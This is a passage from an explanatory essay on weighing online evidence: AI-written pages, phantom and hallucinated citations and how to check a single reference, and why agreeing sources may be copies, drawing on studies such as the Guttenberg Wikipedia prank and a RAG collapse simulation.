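Even a search that returned only AI-written pages could be reliable if the pages were accurate. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false statements became more common as AI-written text spread. They had a language model pick out up to five checkable claims from each page in a subsample, and paid 50 people to look for evidence online. The checkers marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or disputed between sources. The researchers then compared each month's share of refuted claims with its amount of AI-written text. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so they found no sign that errors increased as AI-written text spread.

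Some news coverage overstated this result. The Star's *Artificial Internet* (2026) reported that the fact-checkers found the information "was not wrong". But the study found no trend in errors, which is different from finding no errors, and its test could have missed quite a large trend. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that each checker covered only five pages, about 250 in all. Spread over 33 months, that is seven or eight pages a month, with at most 40 claims in total.

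Suppose 5% of the claims on human-written pages were false, and 10% of those on AI-written pages. As the AI-written share rose from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to about 6.8%. In a sample of 40 claims, the expected number of refuted claims would rise from 2 to about 2.7, which would be very hard to distinguish from chance. With only 33 months to compare, a correlation would have to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The result is decent evidence against a large increase in obvious falsehoods, but AI-written pages could still have twice the error rate of human-written ones.

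The test was also weakest on the kind of claim that matters most here. It counted only refuted claims as errors, and the checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on five pages, or less than two minutes per claim if each page had five. If a page had claimed that engineers moved a small lighthouse in 1911, a checker would probably have found nothing to refute it and chosen "not enough evidence", even if an AI system had invented the story. Dolezal himself said afterwards that AI may be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims". The checkers also relied on web searches, although their instructions told them to use established sources, so a false claim repeated on several pages could have passed as supported.

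The experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a more direct comparison because it scored individual pages. An AI judge, given a reference answer to each query, rated 52% of the original web pages as correct, 67% of the AI-written articles based on those pages, and 38% of the deliberately misleading ones. The articles probably scored higher than the originals because each drew on several pages and was more likely to include the right answer. The scores are rough, since the judge was a language model and checked only whether each page answered one question correctly. Still, they show that an AI-written page can be better than its sources when the model has good material to work from.

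A model might write a page about a town's lighthouse by summarising the historical society's journal, or it might have no source material, only an instruction to write 800 words. A reader often can't tell which from the finished page, so looking for the page's sources is more useful than asking whether an AI system wrote it.

### Why none of these shares is f

Most of the text counted in these shares is irrelevant to the lighthouse, like the million recipe pages. To estimate f from any of these shares, the woman would need to know how likely it is that somebody used a model to generate a page about this lighthouse, that the model invented this particular story, and that her search would return the page. None of the studies measured these probabilities.

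The shares may still help show which searches are more exposed. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six groups by PageRank, counting the best-linked sites as the most central. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI-written text. The share rose with each less central group and reached 27.5% in the last, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The pattern was nearly the same when they compared groups with the same mix of languages, page lengths and address types. The two least central groups accounted for 79% of the growth in AI-written text since December 2021.

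Someone who searches for the boiling point of water will find it on a well-known reference site. A search about the lighthouse may turn up nothing better than a travel blog and a list of moved buildings. If obscure queries generally lead to less central sites, they should return more AI-written text than ordinary queries. This is an inference, because Visokay and colleagues measured how sites are linked, not which queries lead to them. The Bing results don't test it either, because those queries were titles of wikiHow articles, chosen to resemble common how-to searches.

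The difference in authorship is also fairly modest. Even in the least central group, nearly three quarters of pages showed no AI involvement, and some of the people who know most about the lighthouse may publish there. Differences in accuracy may matter more. Models are most likely to guess about facts that appear rarely in their training text, so an AI-written page about the lighthouse is probably less reliable than one about the boiling point of water. If both effects hold, f rises for obscure claims because searches return more AI-written pages and a larger share of them are wrong.

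A researcher could test this by searching in the same way for matched sets of true and false claims, some about famous events and some about obscure local ones. Scoring the results for authorship and accuracy would show how much each contributes to f.

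## Checking that a cited work exists

The list of moved buildings from the woman's first search cites an article in the county historical society's journal. Checking whether that article exists should be easier than checking whether engineers moved the lighthouse, because a society normally keeps a record of everything it has published. But many people would search for the title in Google Scholar instead, which can have an entry for a work that nobody wrote.

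### How an unwritten work gets an entry

An unwritten work can become findable in three steps:

1. Somebody publishes a paper that contains a phantom reference. The author may have garbled a real reference or accepted one that a chatbot made up.
2. Google Scholar can't match the reference and creates a citation-only entry for it.
3. Other people see the entry, assume that the work is real and cite it, which raises the citation count on the entry.

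Tay suspects that Google Scholar waits until several papers cite the same work before creating an entry for it. These entries are easy to recognise on the site because they have the word "citation" in front of the title, no abstract and usually no link to the full text. The label can get lost when reference managers and library systems pass the details on. Some library systems turn a phantom reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to order a copy from another library.

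Few people check references carefully enough to break the cycle. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers for *GhostCite*, a study of invalid citations in computer science. Thirty-nine admitted to pasting in reference details from the internet without checking them. When asked for their main source of such details, nearly three quarters of those who answered named Google Scholar's "Cite" button. Of the 30 who reviewed papers for conferences or journals, 23 did not check reference lists thoroughly.

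OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to drop unmatched references instead of creating entries for them. The commercial indexes Scopus and Web of Science let users search unmatched references, but only through separate features that Tay describes as somewhat obscure. An index that drops unmatched references may still count a phantom reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title if it matches too loosely.

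How much a citation-only entry counts against a work depends on whether a real version should be online. If a journal puts every issue online, a genuine article from 2021 should have an ordinary entry with a link, so a citation-only entry is a reason to doubt that the article exists. But a genuine article in a journal that a historical society printed in the 1950s and never digitised could have nothing better than a citation-only entry, so finding one is little evidence either way.

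### A template that collected 398 citations

Phantom references could attract hundreds of citations before chatbots existed. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced the origin of one that cited "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. Kroonenberg noticed it in an Elsevier journal's instructions to authors because he had once had a colleague named Van de Geer. He tried hard to find the article but couldn't. A journal with almost the same name as the one cited existed, but it started in 2002, and the reference gave the volume as 163. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs.

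In October 2017, Web of Science listed 398 works that cited the nonexistent article. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two thirds of these had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series. Harzing read some of the citing papers and saw that the article often came first or last in the reference list. She found the explanation in a conference's submission template, which ended with a sample reference list that authors were meant to type over. Some had left part of it in. Fewer than 0.5% of Procedia's nearly 85,000 papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to make the article look influential.

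In eight of the 12 widely cited papers that Harzing could open, the text also cited the phantom article to support a statement on an unrelated subject. She suspects that numbered references made the error hard to see, perhaps together with a fault in the typesetting software. A reader who looked up one of these citations in an index would have found hundreds more. But most of them came from the template, so they were hardly better evidence that the article existed than a single citation.

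### "Education governance and datafication"

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found a citation to an article he had never written. He described this the following month in a blog post, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, which Pam (2026) quotes at length. A manuscript submitted to a journal he edits cited "Education governance and datafication" as his 2021 article in the *European Educational Research Journal*. He had written for that journal and often wrote about the subjects in the title. A Google search then returned the same title in a different journal, dated 2022, with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson had worked with Piattoeva on other publications, but they had not written this one.

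Google Scholar had a citation-only entry for the work, with 43 citations. Tay noticed that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and suggested that human error might have started the chain of citations. He also warned that the papers came from poor sources and that the dates might be wrong. A reader later checked the citing papers and posted the results under his article. Of the 41 that the reader could follow up, the earliest was dated 31 December 2023 and most were from 2025. The paper dated 2021 had probably been submitted in 2025, according to the journal's records. These findings are better evidence than the dates in Google Scholar because the reader checked the individual papers, and they make chatbots the more likely source.

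The reader also found that the papers cited at least 30 different references, naming more than a dozen journals and publishers. Nine were to nonexistent Routledge books with various subtitles and years, and four were to encyclopedia entries, each with its own fabricated DOI. Only three references to one nonexistent article were identical. If the authors had copied from one another or from Google Scholar, far more of the references should have matched. Most probably got their own version from a chatbot, so the citation count could grow without anyone copying the entry.

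This fits the pattern in which models produce the same predictable details but different arbitrary ones. "Education governance and datafication" is close to a list of Williamson's usual subjects, so several models could easily produce it, but nothing would lead them to the same page numbers. A later paper on the case, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, found that the references recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

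A checker can also look for variation between citations of the same title. A real article has one set of authors, and normally one journal and one set of page numbers. A preprint and its published version may differ in year and even in title, but they seldom appear in two journals. If a search finds the same title listed under three journals with three sets of authors, the work probably doesn't exist, however many papers cite it.

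### How common phantom references are

In the largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided deciding whether any particular reference was a phantom. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers published since 2020. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found matches for 95.1% of the references. After removing non-academic sources and repairing badly extracted titles, they had 1.54% left, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

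Some references still had no match. The unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the team treated the earlier level as the ordinary rate of typing errors, extraction faults and gaps in the indexes, and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year, the team estimates that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

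This design largely avoids the problem that ruined the first version of İlter's audit, in which faulty extraction made real works look fabricated. Faults cancel out if they were as common before 2023 as afterwards. The estimate assumes that they were, so if authors started citing more obscure reports after 2022, for example, the excess would include some real works. The excess is larger in arXiv subfields where the wording of abstracts suggests heavier use of AI (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the team's interpretation.

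The audit also misses some phantom references. Its Google Scholar step accepts a title if there is consistent evidence that several papers have cited it, even if nobody can find the work itself. This rule avoids rejecting real books and print-only articles, but it would also accept Elsevier's template reference and probably "Education governance and datafication". The audit therefore misses the widely cited phantoms, which are also the most likely to mislead a searcher. Because it checks only titles, it also accepts a real title with invented authors.

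Zhao and colleagues separately counted references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations from other papers. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. This means f, the chance of a hit for a work that doesn't exist, is going up, so finding a title in Google Scholar is becoming weaker evidence that the work exists.

In *The Lancet* in 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues reported a count of fabricated references in biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they checked nearly 2.5 million papers, using an AI system to separate fabricated references from those with only formatting problems, and found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from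 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods. The team had validated the AI system on 500 records, but the value of that test depends on how they chose the records. The 4,406 fabrications are about 1 in 22,000 of the 97.1 million references that the team could verify, so if the system wrongly flagged even 1 real reference in 20,000, it would produce more than 4,406 false alarms. A test on 500 random references could not detect such a low error rate, but checking 500 references that the system had already flagged would be much more informative.

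Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it does not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. The count may also be too low. A commenter on the article pointed out that the audit left out the roughly 23% of references without a working identifier, which may include many blatant fakes.

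Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 phantom references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, nearly twice as many as Topaz's team found in papers from several years. Topaz's team left out references without identifiers and counted only those that the AI system judged fabricated, while Zhao's estimate covers every unexplained rise in unmatched titles. The true number could well lie between the two. Both teams found that the sharpest increase began in mid-2024. Because their methods were so different, this trend is more trustworthy than either total.

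*Nature*'s news team used a third approach, in which people made the final decisions. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, sampled from five large publishers, and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature* then checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 cited only real works, and 13 remained unclear, for example because they cited regional journals in other languages.

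If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. This estimate leaves out any phantom references in the papers that nobody checked by hand, a few hundred of which also carried some risk. However, the rate at the five big publishers may not be typical of the rest.

Peer review doesn't seem to remove many phantom references from the papers it accepts. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Grounded AI, however, finds about ten times as many problem references in submitted manuscripts as in published papers, and its chief executive concludes that publishers catch a large share. Both can be true if journals mostly reject the worst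 manuscripts and leave the reference lists of the others alone. For most journals, prestige is also a poor guide. In PubMed Central, the least influential tenth of journals had clearly higher rates of phantom references and the most influential tenth clearly lower ones, but there was no consistent trend in between.

### Why most flagged references are real

Suppose an automatic checker catches 90% of phantom references and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. If 0.39% of references are phantoms, as in the estimate for arXiv, then 10,000 references include 39 phantoms and 9,961 real ones. The checker flags 35 phantoms and 199 real references. Only 35 of its 234 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

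A flag from this checker is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a phantom by 45. But the odds start at about 1 to 255, so even after a flag the reference is probably real. The same checker would do far better on references that are more likely to be phantoms in the first place:

| Source of the references | Phantom share | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
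|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys in İlter's corrected audit | 0.14% | 13 | 200 | 6% |
| arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | 35 | 199 | 15% |
| SSRN, August 2025 | 1.91% | 172 | 196 | 47% |
| Literature reviews written by a chatbot | 20% | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |

The last row uses an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, in which researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated. The rate varies with the model and the request. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2025 for references in computer science, between 14% and 95% of each model's references were phantoms. The share was 28% for references dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025, a year the models' training data barely covered, if at all. So it helps to know where a reference came from, and a chatbot's reference deserves extra suspicion if its date is recent.

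Manual checks confirm that many flags are wrong. Xu and colleagues ran their own checker over 2.2 million citations in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month looking for the cited works. Of the flagged citations, 51% were real publications, 19% were websites or other non-academic sources, and 5% were real works with seriously wrong details. Nobody could trace the remaining 603 (24%). In a similar audit of computing education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 candidates and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. It used a conservative standard of proof, so some of the others may be hallucinated too.

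A real work can seem not to exist because many people have copied a small error in how it is cited. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited AugMix, a well-known machine learning article, under a title that left out "data processing" and added "under data shift". They traced the error to the copy-reference button on OpenReview, a website where conferences review papers. A checker that compares titles strictly would flag all 16 papers, although the article is real and easy to find.

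### Checking a single reference

Someone with one reference to check can do better than an automatic tool in a few minutes:

1. Resolve the identifier. If the reference has a DOI, enter it on the DOI system's lookup page and see where it leads. Older works often have none.
2. Compare the title and all the authors with the record that comes up. If the DOI fails, search for the title and the authors separately.
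3. Open the journal's own contents page for the volume cited, or the proceedings if it is a conference paper. For a book, look in the publisher's catalogue or a national library's.
4. Read the work to see whether it supports the claim.

A DOI that leads nowhere suggests that the cited work may not exist, but doesn't prove it. In the experiment with GPT-4o, 45% of the references to genuine publications contained errors, often in the DOI. A DOI can also lead to a real but unrelated article, which is why the comparison in the second step matters.

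Comparing the listed authors with the paper's actual authors catches phantom references that a title search would miss. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference with a real title and the right conference but a completely wrong list of authors, all of them prominent in the field. The page numbers were also wrong, since no paper in the proceedings starts on the page given.

The journal's contents page is usually the most decisive check. Xu and colleagues describe a reference to a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. The article appeared in Google Scholar only as a citation, and the same group of researchers kept citing it. The journal's archive had no such article, and the volume and page numbers didn't fit what the journal had published that year. The team suspects that references like this may point to internal papers that outsiders can't see, so the work may exist even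 though the journal never published it.

Checking the contents page also identifies phantoms much more reliably than an automatic flag alone. A phantom article is never listed there, but a real one may also be missing if somebody typed the wrong number for the cited volume. If that happens to 1% of real references, then of the 234 references flagged in the arXiv example, all 35 phantoms and about 2 of the 199 real works would be missing from the contents pages. A flagged reference that is also missing from the contents page would have about a 95% chance of being a phantom, compared with 15% after the flag alone.

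The order of the steps matters most for a chimeric reference, in which nearly every part looks right. Naddaf and Quill analyze one that an AI model generated in a 2025 study. The reference attributes "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022).

| Part of the reference | What a reader would find |
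|---|---|
| First author | Has published on single-session interventions for teenagers |
| Co-authors | Have published with the first author |
| Title | Shares words with the authors' real papers |
| Volume and pages | Plausible for the journal in 2022 |
| DOI | Begins like the journal's other DOIs but leads to no publication |

Looking up the authors would make a reader more confident in the reference, because they do write about this subject. Trying to resolve the DOI would reveal a problem, but genuine references can have bad DOIs too, so the reader should then check the contents page for volume 18, which would show whether the paper exists. If the model had left out the DOI, the contents page would have been the first clear sign of a problem.

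A garbled reference may still lead to a real work. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference had come from a language model, and the journal later corrected it to cite the preprint. A search for Cabanac's papers on the subject would have turned up the preprint.

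If the historical society has no contents page online, the woman should write to the society and meanwhile record the citation as "not checked". If the society replies that it never published the article, that doesn't prove the lighthouse wasn't moved, because whoever wrote the list may have read about the move in one journal and cited another. But she would lose her best reason for trusting the list, and she should check its other references before relying on anything else in it. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 fabricated references were in two of the 50 surveys.

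### Whether the work supports the claim

Suppose the society sends her the article. It reports that in 1911 the harbour board asked an engineer what it would cost to move the lighthouse forty metres inland, but not what the board decided. The citation passes all three checks of existence, but the article doesn't support the claim that engineers moved the lighthouse. Whoever compiled the list may have read the article carelessly or seen only a summary.

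Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than phantom references and harder to detect, and Hosseini calls it the "bigger and more important problem". An audit can check that a work exists by looking up its title, but to check that the work supports a claim, someone has to find the relevant passage and compare the two. Reliable automatic methods for this are still under development.

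Scholars were citing works they hadn't read long before chatbots. Tay cites a 2003 study by Simkin and Roychowdhury, which estimated that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. Eve (2025), in *On citations, AI, and 'not reading'*, argues that this is the underlying fault, because footnotes have become a symbol of scholarship as well as a way to look things up. His remedy, reading every cited work, would also catch phantom references. It takes a lot of time, since a paper can easily have 50 references, but a reader who needs only one claim from the paper has far fewer to check.

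Some AI tools can practically guarantee that a cited work exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Tay describes how a search tool for academic papers can do this. The tool gives each retrieved passage a code, and the model writes only that code after a sentence. An ordinary program then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it has almost no chance to invent one. It can still attach a genuine reference to a sentence that misstates what the work found. A fabricated paper in the index would also pass the check. A general chatbot that searches the open web has less protection. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT for Williamson's phantom article, it pointed to a page that only cited the article.

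When the woman reads the cited article, she should look for the exact claim, checking that it is about this lighthouse and that the move happened rather than was only planned. She should also check the article's sources. If it quotes the harbour board's 1912 minutes recording payment for the finished work, it supports the claim well and gives her another source to check. If it cites only an earlier book, she has to put that reference through the same four steps.

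## Telling independent confirmation from copies

Suppose the woman keeps searching and finds five web pages that all report that engineers moved the lighthouse. She has very strong evidence if five people found this out separately, but only one piece of evidence if four of them took the story from the fifth.

### What makes sources independent

Two sources are independent if, for someone who already knew whether a claim was true, finding it in one would give no clue about whether it was also in the other. The definition assumes this knowledge because good sources often agree. Two newspapers that each sent a reporter to the harbour would both describe the move because it happened. Agreement is a problem when it would occur even if the story were false. This would happen if both papers relied on the announcement of a move that the harbour board later cancelled.

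The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built this condition into a model of witnesses in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A reliable witness reports the truth, while an unreliable one confirms the claim with a fixed probability whether or not it is true. Nobody knows which kind a particular witness is. If a web page has a 40% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable page would contain the lighthouse story a third of the time, then the page contains the story with probability s = 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6 when it is true and f = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 when it is false. One such page therefore multiplies the odds that the story is true by s/f = 3.

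In the model, agreement on an odd detail is also strong evidence, because an unreliable page would seldom hit on "forty metres in 1911" by chance. If it did so one time in a hundred, f would be 0.006 and s about 0.41, so one page would multiply the odds by 68 and two independent pages by more than 4,000. This doesn't apply to copies, because people who copy a story reproduce its odd details as easily as its ordinary ones.

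Bovens and Hartmann also studied coherence, meaning how well a set of reports fits together. They proved that which of two equally surprising sets deserves more belief can depend on how reliable the witnesses are, as well as how coherent the reports are. So the woman can't just note that her five pages tell a consistent story. She also has to ask where each one got it.

### What five hits are worth

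Suppose five particular sources, each with s at 0.6 and f at 0.2, all report the move. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so all five would report a true story with probability 0.6⁵ (about 0.078) and a false one with probability 0.2⁵ (0.00032). The likelihood ratio is 3⁵, or 243. If four of them always copy the first, all five report the story whenever the first one does, and the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3.

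Usually she won't know which case she is in. If c is the chance that the five are copies of one source, then:

likelihood ratio = (c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.6⁵) / (c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2⁵)

| Chance that the five are copies | Likelihood ratio of five hits | Belief, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 36 | 97% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 86% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 100% | 3 | 75% |

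Even a slight suspicion of copying removes most of the value of the extra pages. Five independent sources would all carry the same false story only about once in 3,000 times, so even if the initial chance of copying is only 10%, copying accounts for nearly 99% of the cases in which all five sources carry a false story. The woman would therefore gain more by ruling out copying than by finding a sixth page.

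The figure of 243 also assumes that she chose her five sources before looking. A search engine shows her the pages that mention the move and leaves out those that describe the lighthouse but not the move. If she had consulted seven independent sources and two didn't mention a move, each of the two would halve the odds, and the ratio would be about 61.

### How a false name confirmed itself

Circular reporting happens when a claim seems to have several sources but comes from only one, sometimes because the original source treats copies of its own claim as confirmation. A well-documented case began on the evening of 8 February 2009, the day before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economics minister. According to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, someone anonymously added "Wilhelm" to Guttenberg's ten given names on Wikipedia to see if anyone would notice.

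The next day the newspaper *Bild* printed the name on its front page and asked whether readers would have to remember it. Spiegel Online, a leading news site, used it too. The Irish Times' *German political names take long and short routes to power* reports that dozens of broadcasts, magazines and newspapers fell for the prank.

Meanwhile a Wikipedia editor had removed "Wilhelm" and asked for proof. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*, a reader's account from the time, says that somebody then produced a Spiegel Online article in which the minister gave his full name, "Wilhelm" included. The minister may have recited his names to a reporter, but the writer had apparently looked them up on Wikipedia while the false one was there. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) reports that "Wilhelm" then went back into the Wikipedia article with a press story as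 its source.

That week, someone checking the name would have found dozens of reputable pages that agreed, including one that seemed to quote the minister himself, but all of them traced back to one anonymous Wikipedia edit. The news agency DPA had sent out the correct name, and Spiegel Online later admitted that its writer had received this report but checked only Wikipedia. A searcher who asked where each page got the name, instead of counting the pages that included "Wilhelm", would have sided with DPA. Wikipedia's edit history would also have helped, because its timestamps show that "Wilhelm" appeared there before the newspapers printed it.

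### How AI makes unconnected pages agree

Copying usually leaves evidence, such as a link, a shared sentence or a sequence of dates. Language models can produce matching pages without any such evidence, because even models from different companies often make the same errors.

Suppose the story is false and one AI-written page tells it. Even without copying that page, a second page by a similar model might then tell the story with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2. If the probability for a true story stays at 0.6, the second page multiplies the odds that the story is true by only 1.2 instead of 3.

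A model can also repeat an old human error without naming its source. A language model wrote LLMpedia's encyclopedia article *Karl‑Theodor zu Guttenberg* from memory, without retrieving any web pages. If a model had learned "Wilhelm" from the newspapers of 2009 and put it in such an article, readers could not trace the name back to the prank. LLMpedia does carry a warning that the text may contain hallucinations.

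Chatbots that search the web may find their own earlier answers. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind search-grounded answers). They used 1,019 questions, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and started with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering them. In each round, a model wrote ten answers from the pages it had, then expanded one or more into articles, which became source material for the next round.

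The experiment had three versions. In one, the new articles replaced all the source pages at once. In another, they replaced one page per round. In the third, most realistic version, each new article joined a pool of pages that included all the originals, and a search tool picked the most relevant passages.

Druck and Smith called a question collapsed when all ten answers named the same people or products. For questions that don't ask for a list of names, every pair of answers they compared had to be paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse, although only about 8% had started that way. In the version with a search tool, the rate was between 74% and 83%, depending on the model and question type. The answers did not collapse when the researchers left out the model's own articles.

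In the first round of the Twitch example, one streamer appeared in all ten answers and another in only two. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had appeared in half of the first-round answers was now in all ten, while another who had come up often was gone. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained each time. Someone who asked the chatbot ten times at the end of any one run would have seen perfect agreement, but on a list that differed from run to run.

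The models cited their own articles far more often than the original pages. After one round of replacing a single page, they cited the article they had written 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector labelled AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones. The models' articles answered the questions more directly, but that explains only part of the gap. Among pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited their own 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%.

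These results come from a simulation, and nobody has shown that real chatbots are collapsing in this way. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that Graphite, the company behind the research, advises businesses on their visibility in AI search and so has a stake in the subject. Druck and Smith also added no new human-written pages as the rounds went on. They estimate that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were at least partly AI-generated, but they couldn't tell how many came from ChatGPT's own answers.

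The experiment also left out factual questions, for which agreement is normally good, so it doesn't measure how readily a chatbot would confirm its own false story about a lighthouse. But it gives reason to worry that a chatbot could invent the story, a travel writer could publish it, and the chatbot could later prefer the travel writer's article to a parish history that never mentions a move.

### AI-written encyclopedias as sources

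Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's xAI launched in October 2025, often doesn't provide independent confirmation of what Wikipedia says. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that many of its articles credited Wikipedia at the end. Law's *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.79, compared with about 0.62 for mismatched articles. Similarity alone doesn't prove copying, since two accurate articles on one subject should resemble each other, but together with the credits it makes a shared origin likely.

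Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles and found that a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. But *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's sources are of lower quality overall, because although it cites more academic and government sources than Wikipedia, it also cites more user-generated material. It has 42 citations to the Nazi website Stormfront, for example, which English Wikipedia never cites.

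Chatbots do cite Grokipedia, though not often. Law, who works for the marketing software company Ahrefs, counted 356,200 citations of it in the company's collection of AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 24.9 million, about 70 times as many. The gap in search traffic was much larger, with Ahrefs estimating that Wikipedia got about 1,600 times as much as Grokipedia. Storyboard18 reports an estimate by another marketing firm, Profound, that Grokipedia accounted for 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. These figures date from the site's first few months and don't count errors.

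If a chatbot cites Grokipedia for a fact that Grokipedia took from Wikipedia, a reader who checks Wikipedia will seem to have three sources that agree, but she has only one, and it could be out of date. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) describes a long gap in Grokipedia's updates. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* ("Grok has started checking articles in Elon Musk's AI encyclopedia again") that updates resumed later that year. If a Wikipedia editor corrected an error during the gap, Grokipedia could have kept the error and would then have looked like an independent source for it.

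Grokipedia can still be a good place to find leads. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, thinks the site shows that AI is quite good at finding details in remote corners of the internet. If its article on the town mentioned the lighthouse and linked to a scanned newspaper, the woman could ignore the article and read the newspaper.

### When agreement between models is good evidence

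Models sometimes agree because they have all learned the same fact. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search access for references on 101 research topics. He then looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of titles that two models gave and 95.6% of titles that three or more gave.

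Agreement helps here because there are so many ways to invent a title that two models will rarely invent the same one, though both can easily give the title of a famous paper they have learned about. So f is very low when three models give exactly the same title. Asking one model three times helped for the same reason. Of the references it gave once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

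The jump from 16.5% to 95.6% probably exaggerates the benefit. Naser counted a citation as real only if it closely matched a database record, and 58% of the citations he counted as hallucinated fell just short of that standard. When a model with web search looked up 75 of these near matches, it judged 71 to be genuine. Many of the titles that only one model gave may therefore be slightly garbled versions of real ones, and garbled titles are unlikely to match between models.

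Models are also more likely to agree on famous works. The references that Naser confirmed had typically been cited several hundred times, while 50 to 100 citations is normal in these fields. A real article in a county historical society's journal might appear in one model's answers or in none, so the woman shouldn't count its absence from other models' answers as evidence against it.

In several situations, agreement between models would be worth much less:

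- The models search the web and read the same page. Three chatbots that all cite the travel blog are repeating the travel blog.
- The question gives away the answer. If she asks whether engineers moved the lighthouse in 1911, three models can agree just by saying yes. It is better to ask what happened to the lighthouse and see whether they come up with the move, the year and the distance themselves.
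- The false answer is predictable, like the title of Williamson's phantom article, or already widespread, like a popular legend that all the models have learned.
- The models are closely related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs. Some of that overlap is shared knowledge, but two models from one family still give her less of a second opinion than two from different families.

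### Counting origins

To find out how much her five pages are worth, the woman can work backwards from each:

1. Follow the page to its source. Open its links and references, and keep going until they lead to a document or a person with direct knowledge, or until the trail ends. If a page names no source, search for one of its more unusual sentences in quotation marks to see who else has used it.
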